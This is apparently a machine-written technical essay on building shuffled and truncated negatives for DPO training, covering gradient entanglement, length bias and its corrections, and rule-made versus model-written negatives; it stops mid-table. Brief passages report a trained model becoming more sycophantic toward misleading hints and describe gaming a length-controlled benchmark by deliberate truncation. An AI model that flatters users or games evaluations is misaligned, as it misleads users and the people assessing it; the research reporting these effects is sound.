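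τ also says nothing about harm. All four possible swaps of neighbours in the kettle answer have a τ of 0.8. Swapping s1 and s2 tells the reader to boil an empty kettle. Swapping s3 and s4 only moves the remark about acid to after the rinsing, where it does little damage.

Random shuffling rarely produces small changes. Only 4 of the 119 possible reorderings of five sentences are swaps of neighbours, and for ten sentences it is 9 of more than 3.6 million. A developer who wants subtle negatives has to make them deliberately. *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning* (2023) controls how much the order changes by drawing the number of sentence switches from a Poisson distribution with a chosen average. With an average of one, about 37% of documents would get no switch. That is harmless in the paper's method, which labels each sentence according to whether it still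 follows its original predecessor. In DPO, an unchanged copy would produce a margin of zero and no training signal, so the developer should discard it.

Which kind of shuffle is better depends on its purpose. A model in training learns little from damage that it can already detect. *CoUDA* (2024), a method for training coherence evaluators, combines full shuffles with negatives in which a model has rewritten one sentence from the middle of the text. It also filters out negatives that another evaluator scores as too obviously incoherent. Testing whether a model's reasoning depends on its order requires substantial disruption. For this test, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, scramble the reasoning and look for orders with a τ of at most 0.3, which about three-quarters of all orders of five steps satisfy.

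A full shuffle nearly always makes an answer worse, but it leaves many easy clues that the text was reordered. A small swap leaves fewer clues but is more likely to produce an answer that is just as good as the original. For DPO, I expect the useful range to lie between these extremes and to be narrow for many answers.

### When the order doesn't matter

Automated planning has an exact way to describe which steps can move. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) represents a plan as a set of steps and a list of constraints on which steps must come before others. Removing constraints is called a deordering if the plan still works, and a minimum deordering leaves as few constraints as possible.

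The five sentences of the kettle answer form ten ordered pairs, which are the pairs τ counts, but the procedure depends on the order of only three: fill before boiling, fill before rinsing, and boil before rinsing. The remark about acid and the advice on how often to repeat the treatment could go anywhere if phrases such as "that time" and "do this" were reworded. Of the 120 possible orders, 20 satisfy all three constraints, so 19 of the 119 shuffled copies, about one in six, still describe a procedure that works. Some of them read badly, but with slightly different wording they would be false negatives.

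If the order of a list doesn't matter, as with the five sights in Lisbon, every shuffled copy is a false negative. The pair pushes the model towards one arbitrary order and away from another. Over many such lists the pushes should roughly cancel, which wastes training, unless the model memorizes the examples. If the writers followed some habit, such as naming the most famous sight first, the pairs teach that habit.

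The models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* extracted final answers about as well from scrambled worked solutions as from ordered ones, even though worked solutions seem to depend heavily on order. A developer therefore has to decide whether the order is meant for a model or a student before labelling the scrambled version as worse.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, and similar pairs make this more likely. The reason lies in how one training step affects both texts. Let *g*_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let *g*_l be the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along *g*_w − *g*_l. For a small step of size η, the log-probabilities change by about

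$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, making the rejected response less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. The chosen response becomes less likely overall when *g*_w · *g*_l is larger than ‖*g*_w‖², which can happen only if *g*_l is longer than *g*_w. Here are three made-up cases, with changes in multiples of η.

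| Length of *g*_w | Length of *g*_l | Cosine of the angle between them | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 |

The margin grows in all three cases, so the third can't be detected from the loss. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, credits Yuan and colleagues (2024) with identifying this effect, which they call gradient entanglement. It uses the effect to explain why reasoning got worse after DPO training that preferred short solutions.

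Shuffled copies may be especially prone to this problem. They contain the same words as the originals, which should make the gradients similar, and their misplaced words are less probable, which should make *g*_l longer. But nobody seems to have measured the similarity of the gradients or the length of *g*_l for shuffled pairs, and by some measures the two texts are far apart, since changing one into the other word by word can mean rewriting most of the answer.

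According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the lost probability goes to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected. For the kettle question, those might be equally good answers worded differently or worse answers, and the pair doesn't determine which. A developer can at least detect the problem by tracking the chosen responses' log-probability as well as the margin during training.

The proposed remedies mostly weaken the rejected side or support the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor *f* between 0 and 1. On a shuffled pair, changes common to both versions normally cancel, but with this factor a share 1 − *f* of them would remain. If training raised both log-ratios by 10 and *f* were 0.9, the bracket would grow by 1, so training would somewhat favor keeping the answer's wording likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the problem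 to the rejected response's dominant influence on the loss and limit that influence. Fodeh and colleagues instead support the chosen side with extra next-word training.

Researchers disagree about whether similar pairs are useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO gets little useful signal when the two responses are nearly identical, and that the quality of the chosen response usually matters more than the choice of rejected one. *DCRM* (2025) argues for pairs that are close in wording and probability but differ a lot in quality. By that standard, an answer that tells the reader to boil the kettle before filling it is a good negative, while one that moves the remark about acid is a poor one.

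*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal source of rejected responses, assuming that the chosen ones come from the reference model. The rejected responses should then differ from the reference model's output in the opposite direction to the desired improvement, by an amount that depends on β. If β is 0.1 and the improved model should give an answer 100 times less often than the reference model does, that answer needs to be only about 1.6 times as common among the rejected responses as in the reference model's output. Good negatives would therefore look much like the model's ordinary answers, unlike random shuffles, which a competent model almost never writes.

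### Who has trained on reordered text?

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the closest match in reward-model training. Its preference pairs come from children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia, and the rejected texts are shuffled passages, mismatched continuations, or continuations cut off mid-sentence. The shuffled texts are meant to penalize incoherence, and the truncated ones to penalize stopping too soon. The reward model then guides reinforcement learning. It can't use length to tell a shuffled passage from the original, but it could still rely on a misplaced "Then" or "he".

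The nearest match in DPO is *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026), which concerns videos. It joined short generated clips of different actions in the same scene and asked models what happened in what order. The chosen answer gave the actual order. The rejected answer swapped the positions of some action descriptions or replaced them with others from the same scene. In one test, the model had to put an unordered list of the actions in the right order.

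| Correct order (%) | Before training | DPO on answer pairs | With video pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.6 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 37.1 | 43.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | 13.2 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

The improvement carried over to VidHalluc, a separate benchmark. On its questions about the sequence of events, the accuracy of InternVL3-9B rose from 39.3% to 83.5% with answer pairs alone. The two Qwen models gained 1.5 and 5.1 points. But InternVL3-9B got worse at matching captions to videos in another test, falling from 76.7% to 70.7%.

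These results show that DPO can teach a model to get an order right when the model has something to check it against. They don't isolate the effect of reordering, because the training also included replaced actions and questions about single clips. Action lists also differ from essays, because a list in the wrong order still reads well and the model has to check the video to reject it, whereas it can usually recognize a shuffled essay from the wording.

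The video pairs in the last column resemble shuffled pairs because the margin compares the same words in two contexts. Each video pair keeps the answer fixed and changes the video, so anything that makes the answer more likely regardless of the video cancels out. The same cancellation occurs for a sentence that shuffling has moved. Adding these pairs improved ordering for all three models, though only slightly for the smallest.

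Even here, some labels were doubtful. Human reviewers judged 81% of a small sample of ordering-list examples to be correct, compared with 95% of the multiple-choice ones.

### Scrambled reasoning as a reward

The best controlled comparison of reordering with truncation comes from Yu and colleagues, who wanted models to rely on their written reasoning instead of deciding on an answer and then justifying it. They used reinforcement learning on reasoning, without preference pairs, and the model never learned to avoid scrambled text itself.

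Their method starts with a correct solution and treats each line of the reasoning as a step. A program makes two scrambled versions, and a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probability of the final answer after the original reasoning and after each scrambled one. The score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(\tilde s_1) + \ell(\tilde s_2)\big),$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, *s* is the original reasoning, and the other two are the scrambled versions. A high score means that the answer depended on the order of the steps. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the correct ones receive a bonus or a penalty according to how their scores rank, on top of the usual reward for a right answer. Ranking turned out to be important. With raw scores, the model did worse than with no order reward at all.

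Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on one kind of logic problem and one kind of number puzzle, then tested it on five other kinds of problem. They compared their reward with two others, Early Answering and CIR, which truncate the reasoning and measure how much the answer or its probability changes. They first tested on 100 problems of each kind and later repeated the test with 500.

| Reward | Accuracy, 100 problems each | Accuracy, 500 problems each | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
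|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0% | 35.9% | 1,331 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 43.6% | 1,890 |
| Plus truncation (Early Answering) | 34.2% | 34.3% | 350 |
| Plus truncation (CIR) | 34.2% | 35.4% | 316 |
| Plus scrambling (CRoS) | 46.8% | 44.9% | 1,762 |

The benefit of scrambling was only 1.3 points on the larger test, down from 5.0, and a gain that small could be noise. The benefit was 1.7 points across all five difficulty settings, and 3.0 points for a 12-billion-parameter version of the model. The harm from truncation is much clearer, at 8 to 9 points on the larger test.

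Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to truncation removing information as well as interrupting the argument. A model can earn the reward by writing reasoning so thin that the answer is partly a guess, because guesses change easily. Scrambling keeps all the steps, so a model can't earn the reward this way. Only 27% to 30% of the reasoning written under the truncation rewards explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under scrambling.

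However, the damage depended on the training data. When the model trained on the number puzzle alone, CIR scored 43.4%, compared with 39.2% for rewarding only correct answers and 45.0% for scrambling. With five kinds of game in the training data, all four methods scored between 39% and 41%.

The scrambling reward also had side effects. Yu and colleagues added hints at wrong answers to the problems, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain number. When a hint changed its answer, the trained model acknowledged the influence 34.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% after training on correct answers alone. But it also followed the hints more often. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, the highest of any method tested, compared with 0.139 after training on correct answers alone and 0.106 before training. It also became less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu and colleagues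 suspect that a model that relies more on its written reasoning is also more likely to follow that reasoning when it is wrong.

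## How do truncated negatives interact with length bias?

Truncated negatives add to length bias because the chosen response is the longer one in every pair. The usual corrections for length bias also work badly on these pairs. Some of them lower the probability of the correct opening that both responses share, and another weakens the training signal from a pair most when the most text is missing. Methods that shorten both responses discard most of the evidence about completeness.

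### Where does length bias come from?

Some length bias comes from the labels. People and models that compare answers tend to pick the longer one, although the average difference is often small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports averages of 956 and 940 characters, and finds that length alone isn't enough to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The gap can be much larger when the two responses come from different models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls length a "trivial shortcut" in its pairs from Qwen and Gemma models.

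Differences of 2% to 8% in the labels don't explain how much DPO lengthens answers. Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. In newer experiments, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*) found that DPO lengthened answers by 63% and 68% for two models with only basic instruction training, and by 3% and 30% for two models trained more thoroughly.

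DPO's sum over tokens is a second source of length bias. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01, regardless of which response is better. A 300-token response then gains 3 and a 200-token response gains 2. If the longer response is the chosen one, the margin before scaling by β grows by 1. If the shorter one is chosen, it shrinks by 1.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much this matters. From a public preference dataset, they took 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set, using either DPO or their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The table gives the model's average score on five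 benchmarks, which was 49.7 before this training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 37.2 to 6.0, possibly because lowering the probability of nearly every token also widens the margin on such pairs. SamPO prevented this, which suggests that DPO's loss contributed to the drop, not just the data.

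Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, which is lower for longer responses. This is correct, but it doesn't show that longer responses have more influence on training. The gradient of a probability with respect to the model's parameters is proportional to the probability, so the two factors cancel in the parameter update. The number of terms in the sum is the better explanation.

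The third source is the judge that evaluates the trained model. In AlpacaEval, a popular test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied only the baseline model's prompt. Its win rate, which is 50% by definition, rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise but include all the necessary information.

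To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's verdicts with a regression. In simplified notation, it is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + d_x\right),$$

where *q* is the model's quality relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *d*ₓ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction *x*. The fitted coefficient φ measures how much length sways the judge. Setting Δ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this control, the three prompts gave win rates between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

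A developer could deliberately truncate a model's answers wherever they were poor. The model's losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute the losses to length instead of the model. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues slightly penalize large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Neither a raw nor a length-controlled win rate is a good measure of what truncated negatives achieve. The raw rate may rise just because the answers got longer. But if a model's answers grow because they now cover the second half of a question, the regression used to control for length can attribute some of that real improvement to length and remove it.

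### How much length bias do truncated pairs add?

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of a dataset's pairs and shorter in the rest. If a developer replaces a random 10% of the pairs with truncated ones, the share with a longer chosen response becomes 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64%. Shuffled pairs don't raise this share, since both responses have the same length.

| Share of pairs replaced | Chosen longer, with truncated pairs | With shuffled pairs: chosen longer / shorter / equal |
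|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| 10% | 64% | 54% / 36% / 10% |
| 30% | 72% | 42% / 28% / 30% |

Adding shuffled pairs dilutes the length signal but doesn't reverse it, because the chosen response is still longer in 60% of the pairs whose lengths differ.

The shares understate the effect of truncation because truncated pairs also tend to have large length gaps. In Anthropic's dialogues, the chosen response is 3.9 tokens longer on average. Cutting an 80-token answer at a random position removes about 40 tokens on average, so replacing 10% of the pairs with truncated ones would raise the average gap to about 7.5 tokens, and replacing 30% would raise it to nearly 15. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the size of the gap matters as well as how often the chosen response is longer.

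The longer answer in a truncated pair is usually better because it is complete, but the label records only which answer won. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general version of this problem. If all annotators favour an attribute such as length to the same degree, their choices look exactly as they would if the attribute really made answers better. The labels can't show which interpretation is correct, so someone has to choose one. In a dataset that mixes human judgements with truncated negatives, the sensible choice may differ from pair to pair, because the extra length may be padding in one pair and necessary content that truncation removed in another.

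### What do the corrections do to a truncated pair?

Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss:

- *SimPO* (2024) divides the log-probability of each response by its length, and has no reference model.
- Length-regularised DPO, by Park and colleagues, adds a term for the difference in length to the margin.
- SamPO samples tokens at random from the longer response, so that both responses contribute equally many.
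- LD-DPO, by Liu and colleagues, multiplies the contribution of the longer response's extra tokens by a factor *a* between 0 and 1.

If a chosen answer has 100 tokens and its truncated copy has 50, counting the end token in each, they share their first 49 tokens. After those, the chosen answer has 51 more, and the copy has only its early end token. The table gives each token's weight in the margin, leaving out β. The weights apply to log-probabilities for SimPO and to log-ratios for the other methods.

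| Method | Each of the 49 shared tokens | First token after the cut | Each of the other 50 tokens in the chosen answer | Early end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| SimPO | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| SamPO, on average | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| LD-DPO | 0 | +1 | +*a* | −1 |

In SimPO, a shared token has a weight of 1/100 in the chosen answer and 1/50 in the truncated copy, for a net weight of −0.01. The shared opening cancels in plain DPO, but here training pushes down its 49 correct tokens. Their total weight is −0.49, almost as large in magnitude as the +0.51 of the missing text. A model can therefore widen the margin nearly as much by making the correct opening less likely as by making the rest of the answer more likely. Earlier cuts make this worse. Each of the nine shared tokens in a 10-token copy gets −0.09,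 while each of the 89 in a 90-token copy gets only about −0.001.

On ordinary pairs, dividing by length works as intended. Removing this step hurt *SimPO* more than any other change to its design, and made the model's scores rise strongly with length. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, justifies the step with an intuition, not a general rule. If a model labels the data and its reward is proportional to length, dividing by length recovers the underlying quality. This reasoning doesn't carry over to truncated negatives, because a program assigned those labels and they don't reflect a labeler's preference for long answers.

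Dividing by length can also produce incomplete answers. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogues, its replies averaged only 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. In one example, the preferred reply was "I'll give you the links." and the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the model's replies to those of the starting model 79% of the time. Truncated negatives could discourage such short replies, but under this loss they would also lower the probability of correct openings.

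**Length-regularised DPO** still cancels the opening, but it gives the pair less influence. Park and colleagues add α(|*y*_w| − |*y*_l|) to the margin, where the bars denote length in tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(−margin − α × difference in length). Under plain DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The next table shows the starting weights of truncated pairs for two values of α that Park and colleagues used.

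| Tokens by which the chosen answer is longer | Weight with α = 0.01 | Weight with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

A developer would want the reverse ordering. A copy missing its last 10 tokens may be just as good as the original, yet it keeps most of its weight. A copy missing 200 tokens has probably lost something important, but with α at 0.05 it has practically no effect.

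SamPO counts all 50 tokens of the truncated copy, which is the shorter response, and draws 50 of the chosen answer's 100 tokens at random. Whenever the draw misses a token that both responses share, that token counts only on the rejected side, with a weight of −1. Averaged over many draws, the weights are exactly 50 times those of SimPO, so SamPO also pushes down the probability of the shared opening. SamPO leaves out the complete answer's end token in half the draws but always includes the truncated copy's early end token.

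**LD-DPO** gives full weight to the first 50 tokens of both responses, so the shared opening cancels. The first token after the cut is the 50th token of the chosen answer, so it also keeps its full weight. With *a* at 0, the margin is that token's log-ratio minus the log-ratio of the early end token. For the kettle answer cut after s4, the margin would compare writing "Do" with stopping.

This keeps a long tail from outweighing the decision to stop, but it also removes the token that ends the complete answer. The pair would then teach the model to continue without teaching it where to finish, which could encourage the long-winded answers the method was designed to prevent. A larger value of *a* keeps some of the support for stopping in the right place, but also brings back some of the tail's influence.

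BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, gives each annotator a bias parameter that accounts for a preference for long responses. In their length experiment, a response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, so the chosen answer counts as long whenever its truncated copy has lost a third or more of its words. If the developer treats the truncating program as an annotator, that annotator picks the long response in every such pair. Nothing then limits its bias parameter, which can grow until these pairs have almost no effect on the model. If all annotators share one parameter, the truncated pairs push it up, and training also discounts the human judgements that favoured longer answers. On real human judgements, without truncated negatives, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused.

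The published comparisons don't include truncated pairs either, but they do show how the methods perform on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method and measured length-controlled win rates and answer lengths on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 40.2% | 393 |
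| Length-regularised DPO | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0% | 308 |

SamPO is barely ahead of DPO in this comparison, but in Lu and colleagues' own experiments with the same starting model, it scored 32.0% to DPO's 23.2%. Each method looks best in the paper that introduced it, so the rankings are less reliable than the finding that all four corrections gave shorter answers than DPO here.

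### What if both responses are cut?

Two methods from 2025 shorten chosen responses as well as rejected ones. *Shallow Preference Signals* keeps the same fraction of each response, while POET (Xiao et al.) cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. Both methods keep the original labels. The idea is that most of the difference between a good response and a bad one is already visible near the beginning.

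The results mostly support this for ordinary preference data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, DPO on full responses raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and training on the first 40% gave 24.9%. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain, at 21.1%.

Reward models trained on shortened responses showed a similar pattern. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with the first 40% of each response and 69.9% with the first quarter. Accuracy changed more on some types of question, and in both directions. On the same dataset, keeping half of each response lowered accuracy on chat questions from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised it on reasoning questions from 70.4% to 77.7%.

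POET produced larger gains, especially for the two models with only basic instruction training.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | DPO with POET, length-controlled | DPO, raw | DPO with POET, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.9% | 29.5% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% |

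The two instruction-tuned models' answers became 13% to 19% shorter, and their raw win rates fell while their length-controlled win rates rose. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to the judge's preference for longer answers. This is plausible, but some of the shorter answers may also have left out something useful, which neither win rate can rule out.

These methods remove most of the training signal from a truncated negative. *Shallow Preference Signals* at 50% would keep the first 50 tokens of the chosen answer and the first 25 of the copy. No end token remains, so the pair amounts to ordinary next-word training on tokens 26 to 50. POET would keep 50 tokens of each, which leaves a comparison between the first token after the cut and the early end token, as in LD-DPO with *a* at 0. If the program didn't count the end token when measuring length, and dropped it when cutting,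 the two responses would be identical and the pair would provide no training signal.

To check whether cutting the longer response reverses the ranking of a pair, Xiao and colleagues cut it, had a model finish it, and used a reward model to compare the result with the shorter response. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs. This shows that a good opening usually leads to a good answer, but it doesn't test whether an answer that stops at the cut is good enough, because the model completes each cut response before the reward model scores it.

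Their theory also assumes that, after a sufficiently long opening, the two responses have about the same future reward. Truncated pairs violate this assumption because their openings are identical and the whole difference in quality lies in what follows. The copy of the kettle answer ends after s4, while the original goes on to answer the second half of the question.

The success of these methods is therefore better evidence about ordinary preference data than about completeness. Responses in that data usually differ from the first sentence onward, so a model can learn a lot from those differences without seeing the end. *Shallow Preference Signals* also trained separate reward models for different qualities, and the results give a faint sign of what such a model misses. Keeping only the first 40% of each response left accuracy on helpfulness at about 0.90 but lowered accuracy on following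 instructions from 0.91 to 0.86. Judging whether a response followed an instruction with several parts may require reading all of it. The paper warns that training on shortened responses may improve scores without bringing models closer to what people want.

### What do developers do about length?

Some developers filter out pairs whose lengths differ too much. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) drops pairs that differ by more than 100 words, so that the two responses differ as much as possible in quality and as little as possible in other ways. Length and quality are hard to separate in truncated negatives, and a fixed limit affects short and long answers differently. If the cuts are random, a 100-word limit would keep about two-thirds of the truncated copies of a 150-word answer, including some that had lost most of their text.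 It would keep only a sixth of the copies of a 600-word answer, all of them cut near the end, where the missing text is more likely to be dispensable. A limit set as a fraction of the answer's length would at least treat short and long answers alike.

Others use a loss that divides by length. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a large comparison of preference datasets, did so in all its DPO training. The standard DPO loss is not length-normalised, although the paper describes it as inherently so. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that dividing by length reduces the length shortcut. Adding truncated negatives to such a set-up will lower the probability of correct openings, and people may not notice because the effect comes from a setting in the training code.

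Masking the shared opening, so that its tokens don't count in the loss, would prevent this. The developers of Ling, a family of Chinese language models, used a similar mask on pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. They masked everything except the formatting so that DPO wouldn't penalize valid reasoning. In the 100-token example, masking would leave 51 tokens on the chosen side and only the early end token on the rejected side. If the loss then divides by the number of unmasked tokens, the early end token has a weight of −1 and each of the 51 chosen tokens about +0.02, so stopping too early would count as much as all the missing text together.

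The Ling developers also tried length-regularised DPO. It shortened the models' answers, but plain DPO performed better overall, particularly on mathematics and programming. They suspect that hard problems need long solutions and that the length correction weakened the training signal from those examples. Truncated negatives would lose influence in the same way.

Corrections for length have caused similar trouble in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two such corrections, one of which balanced the lengths in the data. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also notes that existing corrections often go too far. It aims only to stop length from affecting the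 reward when two answers are equally correct.

By that standard, a developer has no reason to correct for the length difference in a good truncated pair, since the shorter answer is worse. Applying a length correction to the ordinary pairs and plain DPO to the truncated ones would make more sense. The truncated pairs would still teach the model to write longer answers in general, so the developer would also need to limit their share of the data or add pairs in which the complete answer is shorter.

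## Do negatives made by rule work as well as those written by a model?

Rule-made negatives can work well if the rule copies a mistake that the model often makes. Supporters of rules argue that a model-written negative may be a good answer with the wrong label, and there is good evidence that mislabelled answers do damage. Their other argument, that training ignores unrealistic negatives, doesn't hold for DPO, which gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. No published experiment seems to compare shuffled or truncated answers with a model's own mistakes under DPO, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of negative.

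### The argument for rules

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning*, worked with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. These models tend to fill blanks far from the prompt with words copied from it or with very common words such as "the". To train this out, Seo and colleagues made rejected responses by keeping a good answer up to a random point and then repeating the last few tokens they had kept over and over. They also put an end token at a random position in the rejected response so that the model would learn not to stop in the middle.

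Apart from a small term that trains the model to fill in blanks in the good answer, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right).$$

It divides by length and has no reference model. Each pair's weight in the gradient is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\right).$$

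If the model would never write the rejected response, log π(*y*_l | *x*) is very low and *s* is close to zero, so the pair has almost no effect. A response that the model wrote is probable, so its pair gets a large weight. If that response was in fact good, training pushes the model strongly away from a good answer. Seo and colleagues conclude that false negatives are much more harmful than unrealistic ones.

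Even under this loss, a shuffled answer would keep most of its weight. Suppose the kettle answer has 75 tokens and the model assigns the shuffled copy a probability 500 million times lower than the original's. The log-probabilities then differ by 20, or only 0.27 per token. With β at 1, the value Seo and colleagues used, the weight is 0.43, slightly below the 0.50 for two equally probable answers. The weight would fall below 0.01 only if the rejected tokens were typically about 100 times less probable than the chosen ones.

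The benefit of their training depended heavily on how the model generated its answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for a model with 180 million parameters.

| Way of generating answers | Without the negatives | With the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32.16% | 23.31% |
| Block by block | 14.54% | 37.47% |
| Their best method | 46.32% | 46.92% |

Their best method considers only the 20 most likely tokens for each blank and favours blanks near existing text. Plain sampling can pick any token in the vocabulary. The training made repetition and common words less likely, and may have shifted some of their probability to irrelevant words. Plain sampling can pick those words, but the best method mostly rules them out.

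These results support making negatives with rules that imitate a common mistake. They don't test whether unrealistic negatives are harmless, because this model repeated itself all the time. Seo and colleagues' main experiments didn't include a version trained on model-written negatives, so their case against such negatives depends on the gradient argument.

### Mislabelled good answers do damage

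*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested ways to update a model's factual knowledge. After further pretraining on the new facts, ordinary DPO made all three models worse. The drop was largest for Qwen3 (0.359), where only 13% of the rejected responses were factually wrong. It was only 0.011 for Gemma 4, where 73% were wrong. The models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if rejecting correct answers does harm.

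An experiment with mathematics problems supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write wrong solutions for use as rejected responses. DPO with these solutions raised the target model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. When they stopped requiring the solutions to be wrong, DPO lowered the score to 27.0 instead.

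Rules also produce false negatives, such as the shuffled copies of the kettle answer that still describe a working procedure. Seo and colleagues' argument applies to these copies too. A model is more likely to assign high probability to them than to badly scrambled copies, so that loss would give them more weight. Negatives made by rule are therefore safer than model-written ones only if the rule reliably makes answers worse.

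### Does DPO ignore improbable negatives?

At the first update, every DPO pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the model assigns the chosen response twice or a billion times the probability of the rejected one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*.

The weight falls only once training has widened the gap between the two responses. Until then, DPO keeps pushing down a text that the model would almost never write, and this can affect other texts. Pushing down one token raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If the rejected token's probability is almost zero, the log-probability of another token changes by about

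$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\Big(p_j - \sum_k p_k^2\Big),$$

where *p*ⱼ is that token's probability, the sum covers all tokens, and η is the step size. Only tokens with a probability above the sum gain. The table compares a likely rejected token with an improbable one, in a made-up case with three alternatives. Changes are in multiples of η.

| Token | Likely rejected token: probability | Change in log-probability | Improbable rejected token: probability | Change in log-probability |
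|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 0.30 | +0.44 | 0.60 | +0.14 |
| Second alternative | 0.15 | +0.29 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Third alternative | 0.05 | +0.19 | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| Rejected token | 0.50 | −0.37 | Almost 0 | −1.46 |

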